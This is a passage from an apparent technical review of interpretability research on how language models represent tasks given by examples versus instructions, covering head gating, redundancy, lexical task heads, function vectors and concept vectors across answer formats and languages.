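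The scores of zero also need careful interpretation. Because the loss on the forgotten prompts is subtracted, the total keeps improving without limit as the right answer becomes less likely. Besides removing an ability, the gates can therefore leave on heads that promote wrong answers while closing the heads that would have corrected them. A model that merely ignored its examples would probably still get some queries right, as Llama-3.1-8B did 13 percent of the time with neither examples nor instructions in the tests by Davidson and colleagues.

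The two conditions differ in the number of examples as well as the presence of an instruction. The instruction prompts contain a description and one example pair, while the example prompts contain ten pairs and no description. Some of the heads that the gates separate may therefore respond to long lists of pairs or to the layout of the prompt.

### Many different sets of heads are enough

Nam and colleagues ran the non-contrastive fits with ten random seeds for each model and dataset. The heads identified as important varied from seed to seed. Across all tasks, 84 percent of heads had a facilitation or interference score of 0.5 or higher in at least one seed, but few did in every seed. The table gives the share of heads that reached 0.5 for facilitation, with ranges over the four models.

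| Dataset | Average share | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

The share of heads that matter at least once can only grow with more fits, so the 84 percent is less striking than it sounds. If each syntax fit had picked a random 25.6 percent of the heads, about 95 percent of heads would have appeared in at least one of ten fits, and only about one in a million in all ten. In the real fits, the share appearing at least once is well below 95 percent, and the share appearing in all ten is far above one in a million. Each model therefore has a few heads that nearly every solution needs and a much larger pool from which a solution can draw.

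Some heads facilitate in one fit and interfere in another, depending on which other heads are on. On syntax in the 1-billion-parameter model, 72.1 percent of heads were facilitating in at least one fit and 57.2 percent were interfering in at least one, so at least 29 percent were both.

Redundancy would produce this pattern. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough for a later one to work. A search for the smallest working circuit keeps one of the two and drops the other. In causal head gating, the push towards closed gates would have the same effect. One run would label the first head facilitating and the second irrelevant, and the next run might reverse the labels even though the model had not changed.

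Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for alternative circuits. They worked mainly with GPT-2 on identifying who receives something in a sentence, and selected connections between components instead of whole heads. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit got every answer right with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, while two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

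Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task has no single privileged mechanism, but their results on whether it has a common core are mixed. Intersecting many circuits left eleven connections, which were enough for over 90 percent accuracy, and three of these were enough for 86.7 percent. When the researchers removed those three from the original circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3 percent, close to guessing. When they searched again without the three, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80 percent. But when they split the task into its two sentence patterns and searched for each separately, they found good circuits without the three connections. Whether a task has a core can therefore depend on how broadly researchers define it, and "learning from examples" is a very broad task.

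Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. Ablating components one at a time would therefore have missed all three.

### What a list of heads can mean

"The heads for following instructions" could mean the heads that every working set includes, or the heads that appear in at least one working set, a list that includes most of the model's heads. The first list can be short. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average of about 25 percent of heads facilitate syntax in a given fit, but the base version has only about ten that do so in all ten fits. Neither list is wrong, but two studies that use different lists could reach opposite conclusions about whether two abilities share heads.

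A third meaning is the set of heads that the model relies on when nothing is switched off. People who ask whether two abilities share a circuit usually mean this, but gating doesn't measure it directly. A fitted mask shows that a set of heads is sufficient when the others are switched off, but the intact model may rely mostly on other components.

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) proposes a probability distribution over masks, given that the model still performs the task correctly, rather than a single list of heads. The distribution distinguishes a head that appears in nearly all working masks from one that appears in half of them, and it can show that two heads substitute for each other. Comparing the distributions for instructions and examples would be more informative than fitting one mask to each and counting the heads they share.

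### Why separable abilities can still share heads

Suppose a model has two heads, P and Q, that both contribute to the answer whether the prompt gives examples or instructions. The model answers correctly if the total support is at least 2.5.

| Heads left on | Support after examples | Support after an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| P only | 3 (correct) | 2 (wrong) |
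| Q only | 2 (wrong) | 3 (correct) |

One mask abolishes instruction following but spares learning from examples, and the other does the opposite. But in the intact model, both heads contribute on both kinds of prompt. Because an answer is either right or wrong, a modest difference in how much each head contributes shows up as the complete loss of one ability and not the other.

Redundancy can have the same effect. If both kinds of prompt normally rely on one head, and each also has its own backup, a contrastive mask will switch off the shared head and one of the backups. This disables one ability and leaves the other working, even though both normally use the same head.

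Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about this inference from double dissociations, in which one patient can do a first task but not a second, and another can do the second but not the first. Many have taken them as evidence of separate modules in the brain. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan produced one in a single small network that learned English past tenses. With 80 percent of its connections removed before training, the network got 75 percent of regular verbs right and 22 percent of irregular ones. When they instead hid the regular ending in much of the training data, it got 38 percent of regular verbs and 97 percent of irregular ones. The undamaged network used the same units and connections for both kinds of verb and made no errors.

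That damage came before or during learning, so it is only loosely comparable to gating a finished model. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) is a closer parallel because it examines damage to a trained network, which reads words by way of their meaning. The damage could impair reading of concrete words more than abstract ones, or the reverse, although the network had no separable components.

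Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, disputes such examples, arguing that fully distributed networks generally show only single dissociations if they are large enough that individual units don't act as modules. Bullinaria considers the disagreement with Plaut mostly a matter of terminology, and also explains how damage to one shared resource can produce a misleading double dissociation. If two tasks depend on that resource to different degrees, performance can be better on the first task after mild damage and better on the second after severe damage.

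The results on plurals rule out that explanation. Example-based prompts did better under the first mask (92 percent against zero), while instructions did better under the second (21 percent against zero). If the masks had only removed different amounts of one resource that both abilities need, the same mask would have been better for both. So the heads can't all contribute to the two abilities in the same proportions. This is a much weaker claim than that the abilities have separate circuits. It is consistent with the seven of 20 FV heads that Davidson and colleagues found in common in the same model.

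*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve of performance. A stroke would produce such an extreme case only by chance, but gradient descent on the contrastive loss searches for one. Even if every gate is fully open or fully closed, 672 heads allow about 10²⁰² masks, and only one has to separate the two kinds of prompt. The transfer to unseen tasks shows that the masks are not flukes of particular words, but it doesn't show that they follow a natural division in the model.

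As a control, researchers could fit contrastive gates to two kinds of prompt that almost certainly use the same mechanism, such as two wordings of the same instructions or ten examples in two layouts. If the gates could switch off one kind and keep the other, on new tasks too, then separating instructions from examples would be weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Researchers could also invert the masks, removing the parts they had kept, as *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) did with masks over individual weights. If a set of weights serves only one task, the network without them should fail at that task and still do the other. The same test on heads would show whether the model can still follow instructions without the heads kept for examples.

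## Heads that name the task under both kinds of prompt

Studies of function vectors and contrastive gates suggest that examples and instructions rely on partly different heads. Yang and colleagues found much more sharing when they selected heads by the words that the heads' outputs decode to. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, some heads write a vector that decodes to "cities" when the task is naming a capital, whether the prompt gives examples or an instruction. They call these lexical task heads. On average over 17 tasks, 73 percent of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

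### Finding heads by the words they write

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each task, write a list of words that describe it. The list for capitals has forms of "city" and "capital", and the one for antonyms includes "opposite" and "reverse".
2. Run many prompts of one kind, either with examples or with an instruction, and keep those that the model answers correctly.
3. Decode each head's output into vocabulary and take the top ten tokens. The head names the task on that prompt if at least one of the ten is on the list.
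4. Select every head that names the task on at least 10 percent of the prompts.
5. Do the same with the other kind of prompt and compare the two sets.

Researchers usually decode a head's output to look for pieces of the answer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives copied names and candidates for the next token as examples. Most of the words decoded from a lexical task head would be wrong answers. The table shows some of the top words for one head in layer 16.

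| Prompt | Top words |
|---|---|
| "The capital city of Japan is" | cities, towns |
| "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" | cities, towns |
| "The company that produces Mini E is" | companies, firms |
| "The country where Band-e Amir National Park is located is" | countries, nations |

This head seems to name the kind of answer the prompt calls for. It doesn't specify the relation, since "cities" would fit a question about Japan's largest port equally well. Other heads come closer to naming the relation, such as one in layer 13 that decodes to "opposite" and "reverse" on antonym prompts.

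To pass, a head needs only one listed word among its top ten, on one prompt in ten. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the list for capitals has fewer than 20, so ten tokens drawn at random would include a listed one only about 0.1 percent of the time. But a head's top words aren't random, and some heads pass on weak evidence. On a prompt about which company makes the Game Boy Advance, the top words for one head are "Quiz", "company", "itors", "ce" and "URI". Yang and colleagues also used only five or six wordings of each instruction. If each wording supplied an equal share of the prompts, a head that responded to just one of them would pass.

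A match can also come from copying. "The capital city of Japan is" contains both "capital" and "city", so a head that copied either word would count as naming the task. That probably doesn't inflate the overlap, because a list of countries and their capitals contains neither word for the head to copy. Words in the query are more of a problem, since they appear under both kinds of prompt. The words counted as naming the park-country task include "nation", and many of the parks have "National Park" in their names. After a list of such parks in Azerbaijan, one head decodes to "federal", "national" and "nation", but it may just be responding to the name.

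Yang and colleagues chose the lists by hand. To check how much this mattered, they also had three language models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Grok 4.2 Beta and GPT-5.4 Mini) write lists, and these selected comparable heads. So the result doesn't depend much on one group's choice of words, although the models would probably produce the same obvious words as a person.

Some tasks have no obvious name to look for. When *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* decoded the whole residual stream after a few examples, the top words for naming a country's capital included "headquarters" and "cities". For naming a food's colour, the top words were possible answers: "yellow", "pink", "green", "purple" and "orange". A list built around the word "colour" would miss them. A rule such as labelling complaints "bar" has no obvious name either, and Yang and colleagues say it's unclear whether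 their findings hold for tasks that are hard to describe in a few words.

### How much the sets overlap

Chance can't explain an overlap of 73 percent. If one kind of prompt selected 100 of the model's 1,024 heads, a random set would share about 10 percent of its heads with them. Even if only 200 heads decoded to meaningful words, two random sets of 100 from those 200 would share only about half their heads. The heads are also fairly specific to the task. Unrelated tasks often have different lexical task heads, while similar tasks, such as two that involve recalling facts, share many.

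Yang and colleagues report that 73 percent of the heads overlap but don't define the denominator, so the number of shared heads is less clear. It would be large under either of two interpretations. With 40 heads in each set, for example, the sets would share about 29 if the figure is a percentage of one set, and about 34 if it is a percentage of all the distinct heads across the two sets.

The 10 percent cutoff matters more. It requires a head to name the task on some prompts of each kind, but not equally often. Here is how five invented heads would fare with two different cutoffs:

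| Invented head | Names the task after examples | Names the task after an instruction | Cutoff of 10% | Cutoff of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | In both sets | In both sets |
| 2 | 60% | 15% | In both sets | Examples only |
| 3 | 12% | 50% | In both sets | Instructions only |
| 4 | 45% | 20% | In both sets | Examples only |
| 5 | 30% | 4% | Examples only | In neither set |

With the lower cutoff, four of the five selected heads are in both sets, but with the higher one only one of four is, although the heads haven't changed. Yang and colleagues varied their cutoffs but reported only how the number of selected heads changed, not the overlap. Measuring the overlap at a stricter cutoff would show whether the heads that name a task most reliably after examples are also the most reliable after an instruction.

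### Patching outputs from one kind of prompt to another

A head that decodes to "cities" under both kinds of prompt might still write two rather different vectors, because ten words capture only part of a vector. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether the outputs have the same effect. They averaged the outputs of a task's lexical task heads over many prompts of one kind, multiplied the averages by a scaling factor, and patched them into prompts that contained only a query, such as "Japan:". They kept the heads and queries the same and varied only whether the averages came from prompts with examples or from prompts with one of several wordings of the instruction.

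The heads' outputs raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they came from prompts with examples or prompts with instructions. Depending on the task, they recovered between 10 and 90 percent of the model's performance. As a control, Yang and colleagues used outputs that the same heads produced on prompts from a related task, such as "The currency used in Japan is". These did not have the same effect, so the effect depends on the content of the outputs and not just on the heads being active.

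This is better evidence of shared content than the overlap is. By contrast, accuracy fell when Davidson and colleagues took the outputs of function-vector (FV) heads from the other kind of prompt. The outputs of lexical task heads seem to depend less on how the prompt presents the task.

A patch that works only when scaled to several times its normal strength shows that later layers can use the information, but not that they rely on it in an ordinary run. The control also doesn't show how much these heads differ from others, since the average outputs of other heads contain task information too. Patching an equally large set of heads whose outputs don't decode to task words would show how much the words matter.

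A head's effect on later components also depends on what else is in the prompt. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models the same three facts about which points in a small network have arrows between them, with one of two instructions. One asked whether a two-step path led from A to C through B, and the other asked whether an arrow led directly from A to C. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1, changing the instruction more than doubled one head's effect on a later head, even though the researchers changed the first head's output by the same amount each time.

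They then edited an early activation in two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, so that the models answered a question about one arrow as if the instruction had asked about another. The same heads began to respond to the other arrow. Mohapatra and Bassett's result is a reason for caution here, although they compared different tasks rather than different ways of presenting one task. Two outputs that have the same effect after a bare "Japan:" could still have different effects in a full list of examples and in a full instruction.

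### How the model gets from the task to the answer

Yang and colleagues describe a second group, retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to the answer itself, such as a particular city, rather than to a task word like "cities". They select these heads with the same cutoffs, using the correct answer in place of the list of task words. Earlier research suggests that such heads can extract many facts about a subject, which for Japan might include "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". Yang and colleagues propose that lexical task heads narrow these down to the kind of fact the task requires.

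They tested this on prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. They replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from prompts that had worked. As they increased the scaling, more retrieval heads had the right answer among their top ten words, and each raised the answer's score by more. So the task heads influence the retrieval heads. To measure how much of the improvement passes through retrieval heads, researchers would need to boost the task heads while holding the retrieval heads' outputs fixed.

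Some lexical task heads can't work this way. Yang and colleagues' examples for translation into French include a head in the model's last layer, which decodes to "French" and "France". It has no later heads to influence, so it can directly only make the word "French" more likely, which would usually be the wrong answer. Selecting heads by decoding therefore includes some that name the task but can't help retrieve the answer.

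The criterion for retrieval heads is also loose. Yang, Cho and Inoue point out that a head scored by how much it raises the right answer may raise wrong answers too. A head that wrote "Seoul", "Beijing" and "Tokyo" would count as a retrieval head for Japan, even though it didn't single out Tokyo. Most retrieval heads may be more precise, but a place in the top ten doesn't guarantee it.

Evidence from a different model supports the order of the two stages. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* decoded the last separator token at each layer of Idefics2. On the task of naming capitals, the token decoded to the separator itself in roughly the first half of the layers, to a word for the task in the next 40 percent, and to the answer in the last 10 percent. This happened with both text and image examples. The evidence comes from the whole residual stream, so it doesn't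 identify the heads responsible.

Yang and colleagues found that models use many of the same retrieval heads for both kinds of prompt, as they do with lexical task heads. The overlap is less surprising for retrieval heads, because both prompts have the same answer. The earlier steps probably differ more because, as Yang and colleagues note, a model has to infer the task from a list of examples but can read it directly from an instruction.

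### Why some prompts work better than others

Small changes in wording can greatly affect accuracy, even if examples and instructions use many of the same heads. When Llama-3.1-8B gave antonyms for the same set of words, it was about four times as accurate with its best prompt as with its worst. Yang and colleagues propose that different prompts activate the same heads to different degrees, and that something else determines the answer when the signal for the task is too weak. Their example is a question about who produced the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The model may have stored the fact that Dodge made it, but can name the film instead when the question has too little influence.

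Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and the heads' outputs were larger on average. The outputs also grew as Yang and colleagues added examples. In 14 of the 17 tasks, their size correlated positively with accuracy across prompts with different numbers of examples. This fits the idea that each example adds evidence about the task, but it only weakly supports the claim that larger outputs improve accuracy. Adding examples changes many things in the model, and anything that grew with the number of examples would also correlate with accuracy.

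The causal evidence comes from the same experiment on incorrect answers, in which boosting the lexical task heads corrected some answers but not all. This makes weak activation a plausible cause of those errors. But the test used only prompts that the model had got wrong, so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. To judge whether stronger activation is better overall, we would also need to know how many right answers the same boost would make wrong.

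A prompt can also suggest a task other than the intended one. Yang and colleagues gave the model "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task was to name the producer, but the answer for the Hwasong-6, a missile, is a country, so naming the country also seems to fit. The model answered "America". Prompts like this activated the lexical task heads for producers less, and those for countries more, than a control prompt with clearer examples did.

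They repeated the test with pairs of numbers. In the control prompts, the examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4" show that the answer is the even number. In the ambiguous prompts, the examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4" fit both that rule and the rule of choosing the first number. On the same queries, the model chose the even number 94 percent of the time after the control examples and never after the ambiguous ones.

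It's debatable whether this is a failure, since both rules fit the ambiguous examples and the model had no reason to prefer the even number. The experiment is more useful for showing that the heads' activity follows the model's interpretation. After the ambiguous examples, heads associated with "first" became more active and heads associated with the even number became less active.

However, the decoded words for the even-number task described it poorly. They included "pair", "two", "duo" and "couple", but not "even". Each list in the prompt had two numbers, so those words could equally well describe the lists. Even readable words from a head can therefore be easy to misinterpret.

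### Two-step questions and code

Most of the 17 tasks need a single fact or a change to one word. Yang and colleagues also tried three that combine two facts, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park. They found separate lexical task heads for the two steps, "country" and "capital city". Patching in both sets together recovered between 12 and 50 percent of performance. The heads for simple tasks evidently contribute to two-step tasks too, but much of the computation happens elsewhere, perhaps including the ordering of the two steps.

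Yang and colleagues then tested longer outputs, using 164 programming problems in Python and JavaScript. The lexical task heads were those that decoded to the name of the programming language. One head in layer 9 decoded to whichever language the problem used. When they amplified the Python heads at a moderate strength while the model was completing JavaScript functions, the model wrote Python 90 percent of the time.

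In the printed example, the model wrote an ordinary JavaScript function with a scaling factor of 1. With a factor of 6, it wrote a Python solution with each line inside a JavaScript comment. With a factor of 10, it only repeated the word "Python". The boost changed the language of the solution, while the surrounding JavaScript still influenced the format. We would expect the repetition at high strength from a vector that decodes to "Python", because it also directly raises that word's score.

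This experiment shows that the heads can steer a long piece of text. It doesn't compare examples with instructions, though, so it adds little to the evidence that the two share heads.

### Why function-vector heads give a different answer

Davidson and colleagues found that only four of the top 20 FV heads in the same model were the same for examples and instructions. The two results are compatible because they describe different heads. When Yang and colleagues located the top 20 FV heads with the standard procedure, they found that these and the lexical task heads were largely separate sets. The two selection procedures also differ in several other ways:

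| | FV heads | Lexical task heads |
|---|---|---|
| A head qualifies by | Raising the probability of the right answer in an uninformative prompt | Writing a vector that decodes to a word for the task |
| Number selected | The top 20 | Every head above the cutoff |
| Selected separately for each task | No | Yes |
| Overlap between examples and instructions | 4 of 20 | 73% on average |

The 20 percent and 73 percent figures come from different ways of selecting heads, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more the model shares one mechanism than the other. A fixed top 20 excludes from the overlap a head that ranks third for examples and 25th for instructions, while the lexical cutoff would keep a head that was much stronger under one kind of prompt. If Davidson and colleagues had selected every head above a low score, separately for each task, they might have found a larger overlap.

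But the cutoffs don't explain why the two kinds of head are mostly different. If lexical task heads help the model find the answer, some of them should also raise the answer's probability enough to count as FV heads. One possible reason most don't is that the shuffled examples in the FV search already reveal the kind of answer, so a head that contributes "cities" adds little, even if it would help a lot when the prompt is only "Japan:".

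The irrelevant text in the search with instructions gives no such clue, so if this explanation is right, lexical task heads that name the kind of answer should score higher there than in the search with examples. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared the lexical task heads with a single set of FV heads for all tasks.

Post-training also affects the two kinds of head differently. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B follows simple instructions well, but the function vector extracted from its instruction-based prompts works poorly. Yang and colleagues found lexical task heads in this base model too. For most tasks it had fewer than the post-trained version, but they were largely the same heads, and patching them had a comparable effect. These heads may help the base model follow instructions without a strong instruction vector.

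Even so, Yang and colleagues regard lexical task heads as only part of the mechanism, since on some tasks they recover as little as 10 percent of performance. FV heads may supply much of the rest. The two kinds of head may also work in sequence, with different FV heads responding to examples and to instructions, then activating the same lexical task heads in later layers. Researchers could test this by adding each kind of function vector to a bare query and decoding what later heads write. If both vectors made the same heads write "cities", then examples and instructions would both act through those heads. If neither did, the model would have at least two separate ways of representing the task.

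## Whether task representations survive a change of answer format or language

Examples and instructions differ in many ways. A simpler test keeps the examples and changes only their language or answer format, for instance by teaching antonyms with French pairs instead of English ones, or with multiple-choice questions whose answers are letters. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) compared such prompts in two Llama models in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* and expanded the comparison in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They found that function vectors (FVs) for the same relation differ sharply between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while another small set of heads represents the relation similarly in every format.

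The larger study covers seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, categories ("apple" to "fruit"), causes and effects ("rain" to "wet"), past tenses and plurals. Each relation appears in three formats:

- Open-ended English, with five solved pairs.
- Open-ended French or Spanish, with five solved pairs.
- Multiple-choice English, with three solved questions that each offer four options, labelled (a) to (d).

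Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The researchers ran them on Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (7 and 72 billion).

### Selecting heads by similarity

They selected FV heads with the usual patching test, averaged over all three formats. To find heads that represent a relation independently of format, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. It ignores the model's answers and compares only which prompts produce similar outputs from a head:

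1. Record one head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for each pair of prompts.
3. Make a second matrix with a 1 for every pair that shares a relation, whatever the formats, and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Compute the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the two matrices. This is the head's concept score.
5. Rank all heads by this score and keep the top few. The sum of their outputs is a concept vector.

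Here is a similarity matrix for four prompts. Each cell gives the similarity for two invented heads, first X and then Y.

| | Antonyms, open-ended | Antonyms, multiple-choice | Plurals, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, multiple-choice | 0.80 / 0.10 | | |
| Plurals, open-ended | 0.30 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.04 | |
| Plurals, multiple-choice | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.08 |

Head X's two highest similarities (0.80 and 0.70) are for pairs with the same relation, so its concept score is 0.83, the highest possible with these six pairs. Head Y's highest similarities are for pairs with the same format, and its concept score is 0. A patching search could still rank Y above X if Y's output does more to restore correct answers.

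A high concept score doesn't guarantee that a head is insensitive to format. In the full set of prompts, 55 percent of the pairs that share a relation also share a question type (open-ended or multiple-choice), and a head can get a fairly good score from those pairs alone. The similarities across formats are therefore more informative than the score. Opiełka and colleagues report that the concept vectors in their 2025 study have an average similarity of 0.8 between prompts for the same relation in different languages, and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

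### How different the function vectors are

Function vectors (FVs) group by format. In Llama-3.1-70B, FVs from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. FVs for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Changing only the language made less difference, and in the 2025 study, FVs from open-ended English and French prompts still grouped by relation.

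The multiple-choice FVs still grouped together when the model answered with the chosen word instead of a letter, which suggests that the letter answers didn't cause the grouping. The researchers also isolated three heads that ranked in the top ten for each format. Within the multiple-choice prompts, these heads' outputs grouped by relation, so the heads do carry information about it, but their outputs for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between question types.

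*Causality ≠ Invariance* concludes that an FV represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", not a format-independent "antonym". But low cosine similarity can't establish this. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, and that all the different parts are perpendicular. Two antonym vectors from different formats then have a cosine similarity of 0.1, although their relation parts are identical. Two vectors for different relations in the same format have a similarity of 0.9. These numbers are close to the reported ones, so the real FVs could also contain a relation part that is the same in every format. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would help to reveal this shared part.

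In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built vectors by a similar subtraction, averaging the whole residual stream over prompts with correct examples and subtracting the average over prompts with incorrect examples in the same wording. This should cancel much of what the wording contributes. The experiment covered twelve tasks, each in eight wordings, and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

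Most of these vectors worked almost as well with a new wording. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy went from 66.5 to 63.2 percent on capitals and from 73.8 to 74.4 on antonyms, but fell from 83.3 to 65.6 on translation into Spanish. Cosine similarity barely helped predict which transfers would work, explaining at most an additional 1.1 percent of the variance in accuracy after accounting for the task. Two vectors can evidently point in different directions and still have the same effect.

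Nadaf's test was easier in one respect. Every wording named the task, as in "The capital of X is", so the vectors never had to supply it on their own. All the wordings were open-ended, so the results don't show whether the vectors would transfer to multiple-choice questions.

### How far the two sets of heads overlap

The highest-ranked FV heads and concept-vector heads are almost entirely different. The table shows how many heads the two rankings share.

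| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets of 100 heads share 28, nearly three times what chance would produce if every head were equally likely to be selected. But both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers. If both sets came mainly from the same 400 heads, they would share 25 by chance on average. The overlap could therefore mostly reflect the layers the heads are in.

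Qwen2.5-7B is a partial exception to the separation. Its top-20 sets share four heads, about eight times the chance level.

Patching still doesn't find the concept-vector heads when the prompts cover more formats. When Opiełka and colleagues used it to score heads on antonyms in all three formats, the top 100 overlapped by 89 percent with the top 100 for English antonyms alone. The difference between the heads found by patching and the concept-vector heads seems to come from the selection method, not from the choice of prompts.

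### Steering the answer to "salty"

The researchers compared the effects of the two kinds of vector using ambiguous prompts that mixed three examples of one relation with two English-to-French translations. When the relation was antonyms, the answer to "salty" could be either "sweet" or "salé". Without intervention, Llama-3.1-70B gave 49 percent probability to "sa", the start of "salé", and 2 percent to "sweet".

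They then added an antonym vector to the residual stream at the last token, varying only the format of the prompts that supplied it. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
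| Multiple-choice English | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The FV from French prompts therefore carried both the relation and a bias toward French. The FV from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model start its answer with a bracket, as if to answer with a letter.

In the larger models, FVs from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as FVs from French prompts did, so the language signal isn't specific to French. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, found a similar effect in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They extracted FVs for translating English into Spanish, German or French, and tested each one on ten target languages. Every vector raised the correct word's rank in languages other than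 the one it was extracted for.

Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten FV heads were the same for all the translation directions compared, so changing the target language seems to leave most of the mechanism unchanged. The improvement in rank doesn't show that the models translated correctly, because a word can rise thousands of places and still be far from the top. To test whether the vector was specific to translation, Laiyk and colleagues removed its direction from the residual stream. This worsened translation into several languages but changed accuracy on general benchmarks by at most one or two percentage points.

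Across the seven relations, FVs generally steered more strongly when the source and test formats matched. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but these persisted more consistently when the formats differed. In a test that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, concept vectors from English antonym prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector seems to strengthen the relation while the prompt determines the language.

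The consistency measure compares the model's full distributions over next tokens after steering with vectors from different formats. Concept vectors produced more similar distributions in all four models. But this measure favours weak vectors, since a vector with no effect would leave the distribution unchanged and appear perfectly consistent.

The "salty" example is more convincing because the concept vectors had large effects there. But the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength of the vectors, so the method may work best on antonyms. In the 2025 study, which used a somewhat different set of relations to select heads, antonym vectors of both kinds had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts. The evidence that concept vectors survive a change of language is therefore stronger than the evidence that they survive a change of answer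 format.

### Whether the format-independent heads affect the answer

Concept vectors have little effect on a prompt that contains only a query. Opiełka and colleagues report 14 percent accuracy with concept vectors and 50 percent with FVs in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2 percent with concept vectors and 58 percent with FVs in the 70-billion-parameter model. They later suggested that FVs can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one already in the prompt.

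The patching test might have missed the concept-vector heads because it copied outputs between prompts of the same format, which could favour heads tied to that format. As a control, *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports patching across formats in Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives the largest average rise in the right answer's probability from patching a single head, and how many of the five strongest heads in this control were in each original top five.

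| Outputs from | Patched into | Largest rise (points) | FV heads in top five | Concept-vector heads in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| French | English | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice | English | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice | French | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| English | Multiple-choice | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| French | Multiple-choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No concept-vector head reached the top five in any direction. However, the control also weakens the claim that FV heads represent each format separately. Patching from one format to the other can raise the right answer's probability by 23 points, which would be hard to explain if the heads' outputs for multiple-choice and open-ended prompts had nothing in common. This is consistent with the outputs sharing a component for the relation that is hidden by a larger component for the format. Patching into multiple-choice prompts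 had almost no effect, so the rankings there are weak evidence about either kind of head.

Concept-vector heads may be format-independent and still have a causal role. Patching would miss a head that works only in combination with others, or only when the examples still show the relation. The steering results show that these heads' outputs can change answers, at least when amplified ten or fifteen times. Ablation is needed to test whether a model relies on them at their normal strength.

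Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, ran such an ablation in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The task was to complete sequences of words that followed an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA followed by B. They used RSA to select concept-vector heads, with prompts that varied in response format and in whether the sequence used English words, German words or symbols. They then zeroed growing numbers of these heads and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads.

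| Heads removed | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept-vector heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Heads most similar to human brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Averaged over the first 30 percent of heads removed, ablating concept-vector heads did more damage than ablating random heads in all 17 models. So these heads contribute to performance, though less than FV heads. Some of the damage may come from something else, because the random heads weren't drawn from the same layers and the ablation included any FV heads that also had high concept scores. The ablated sets are also much larger than those used for steering. In Llama-3.1-70B, 19.5 percent of heads is about 1,000, while the concept vector in the "salty" example used five.

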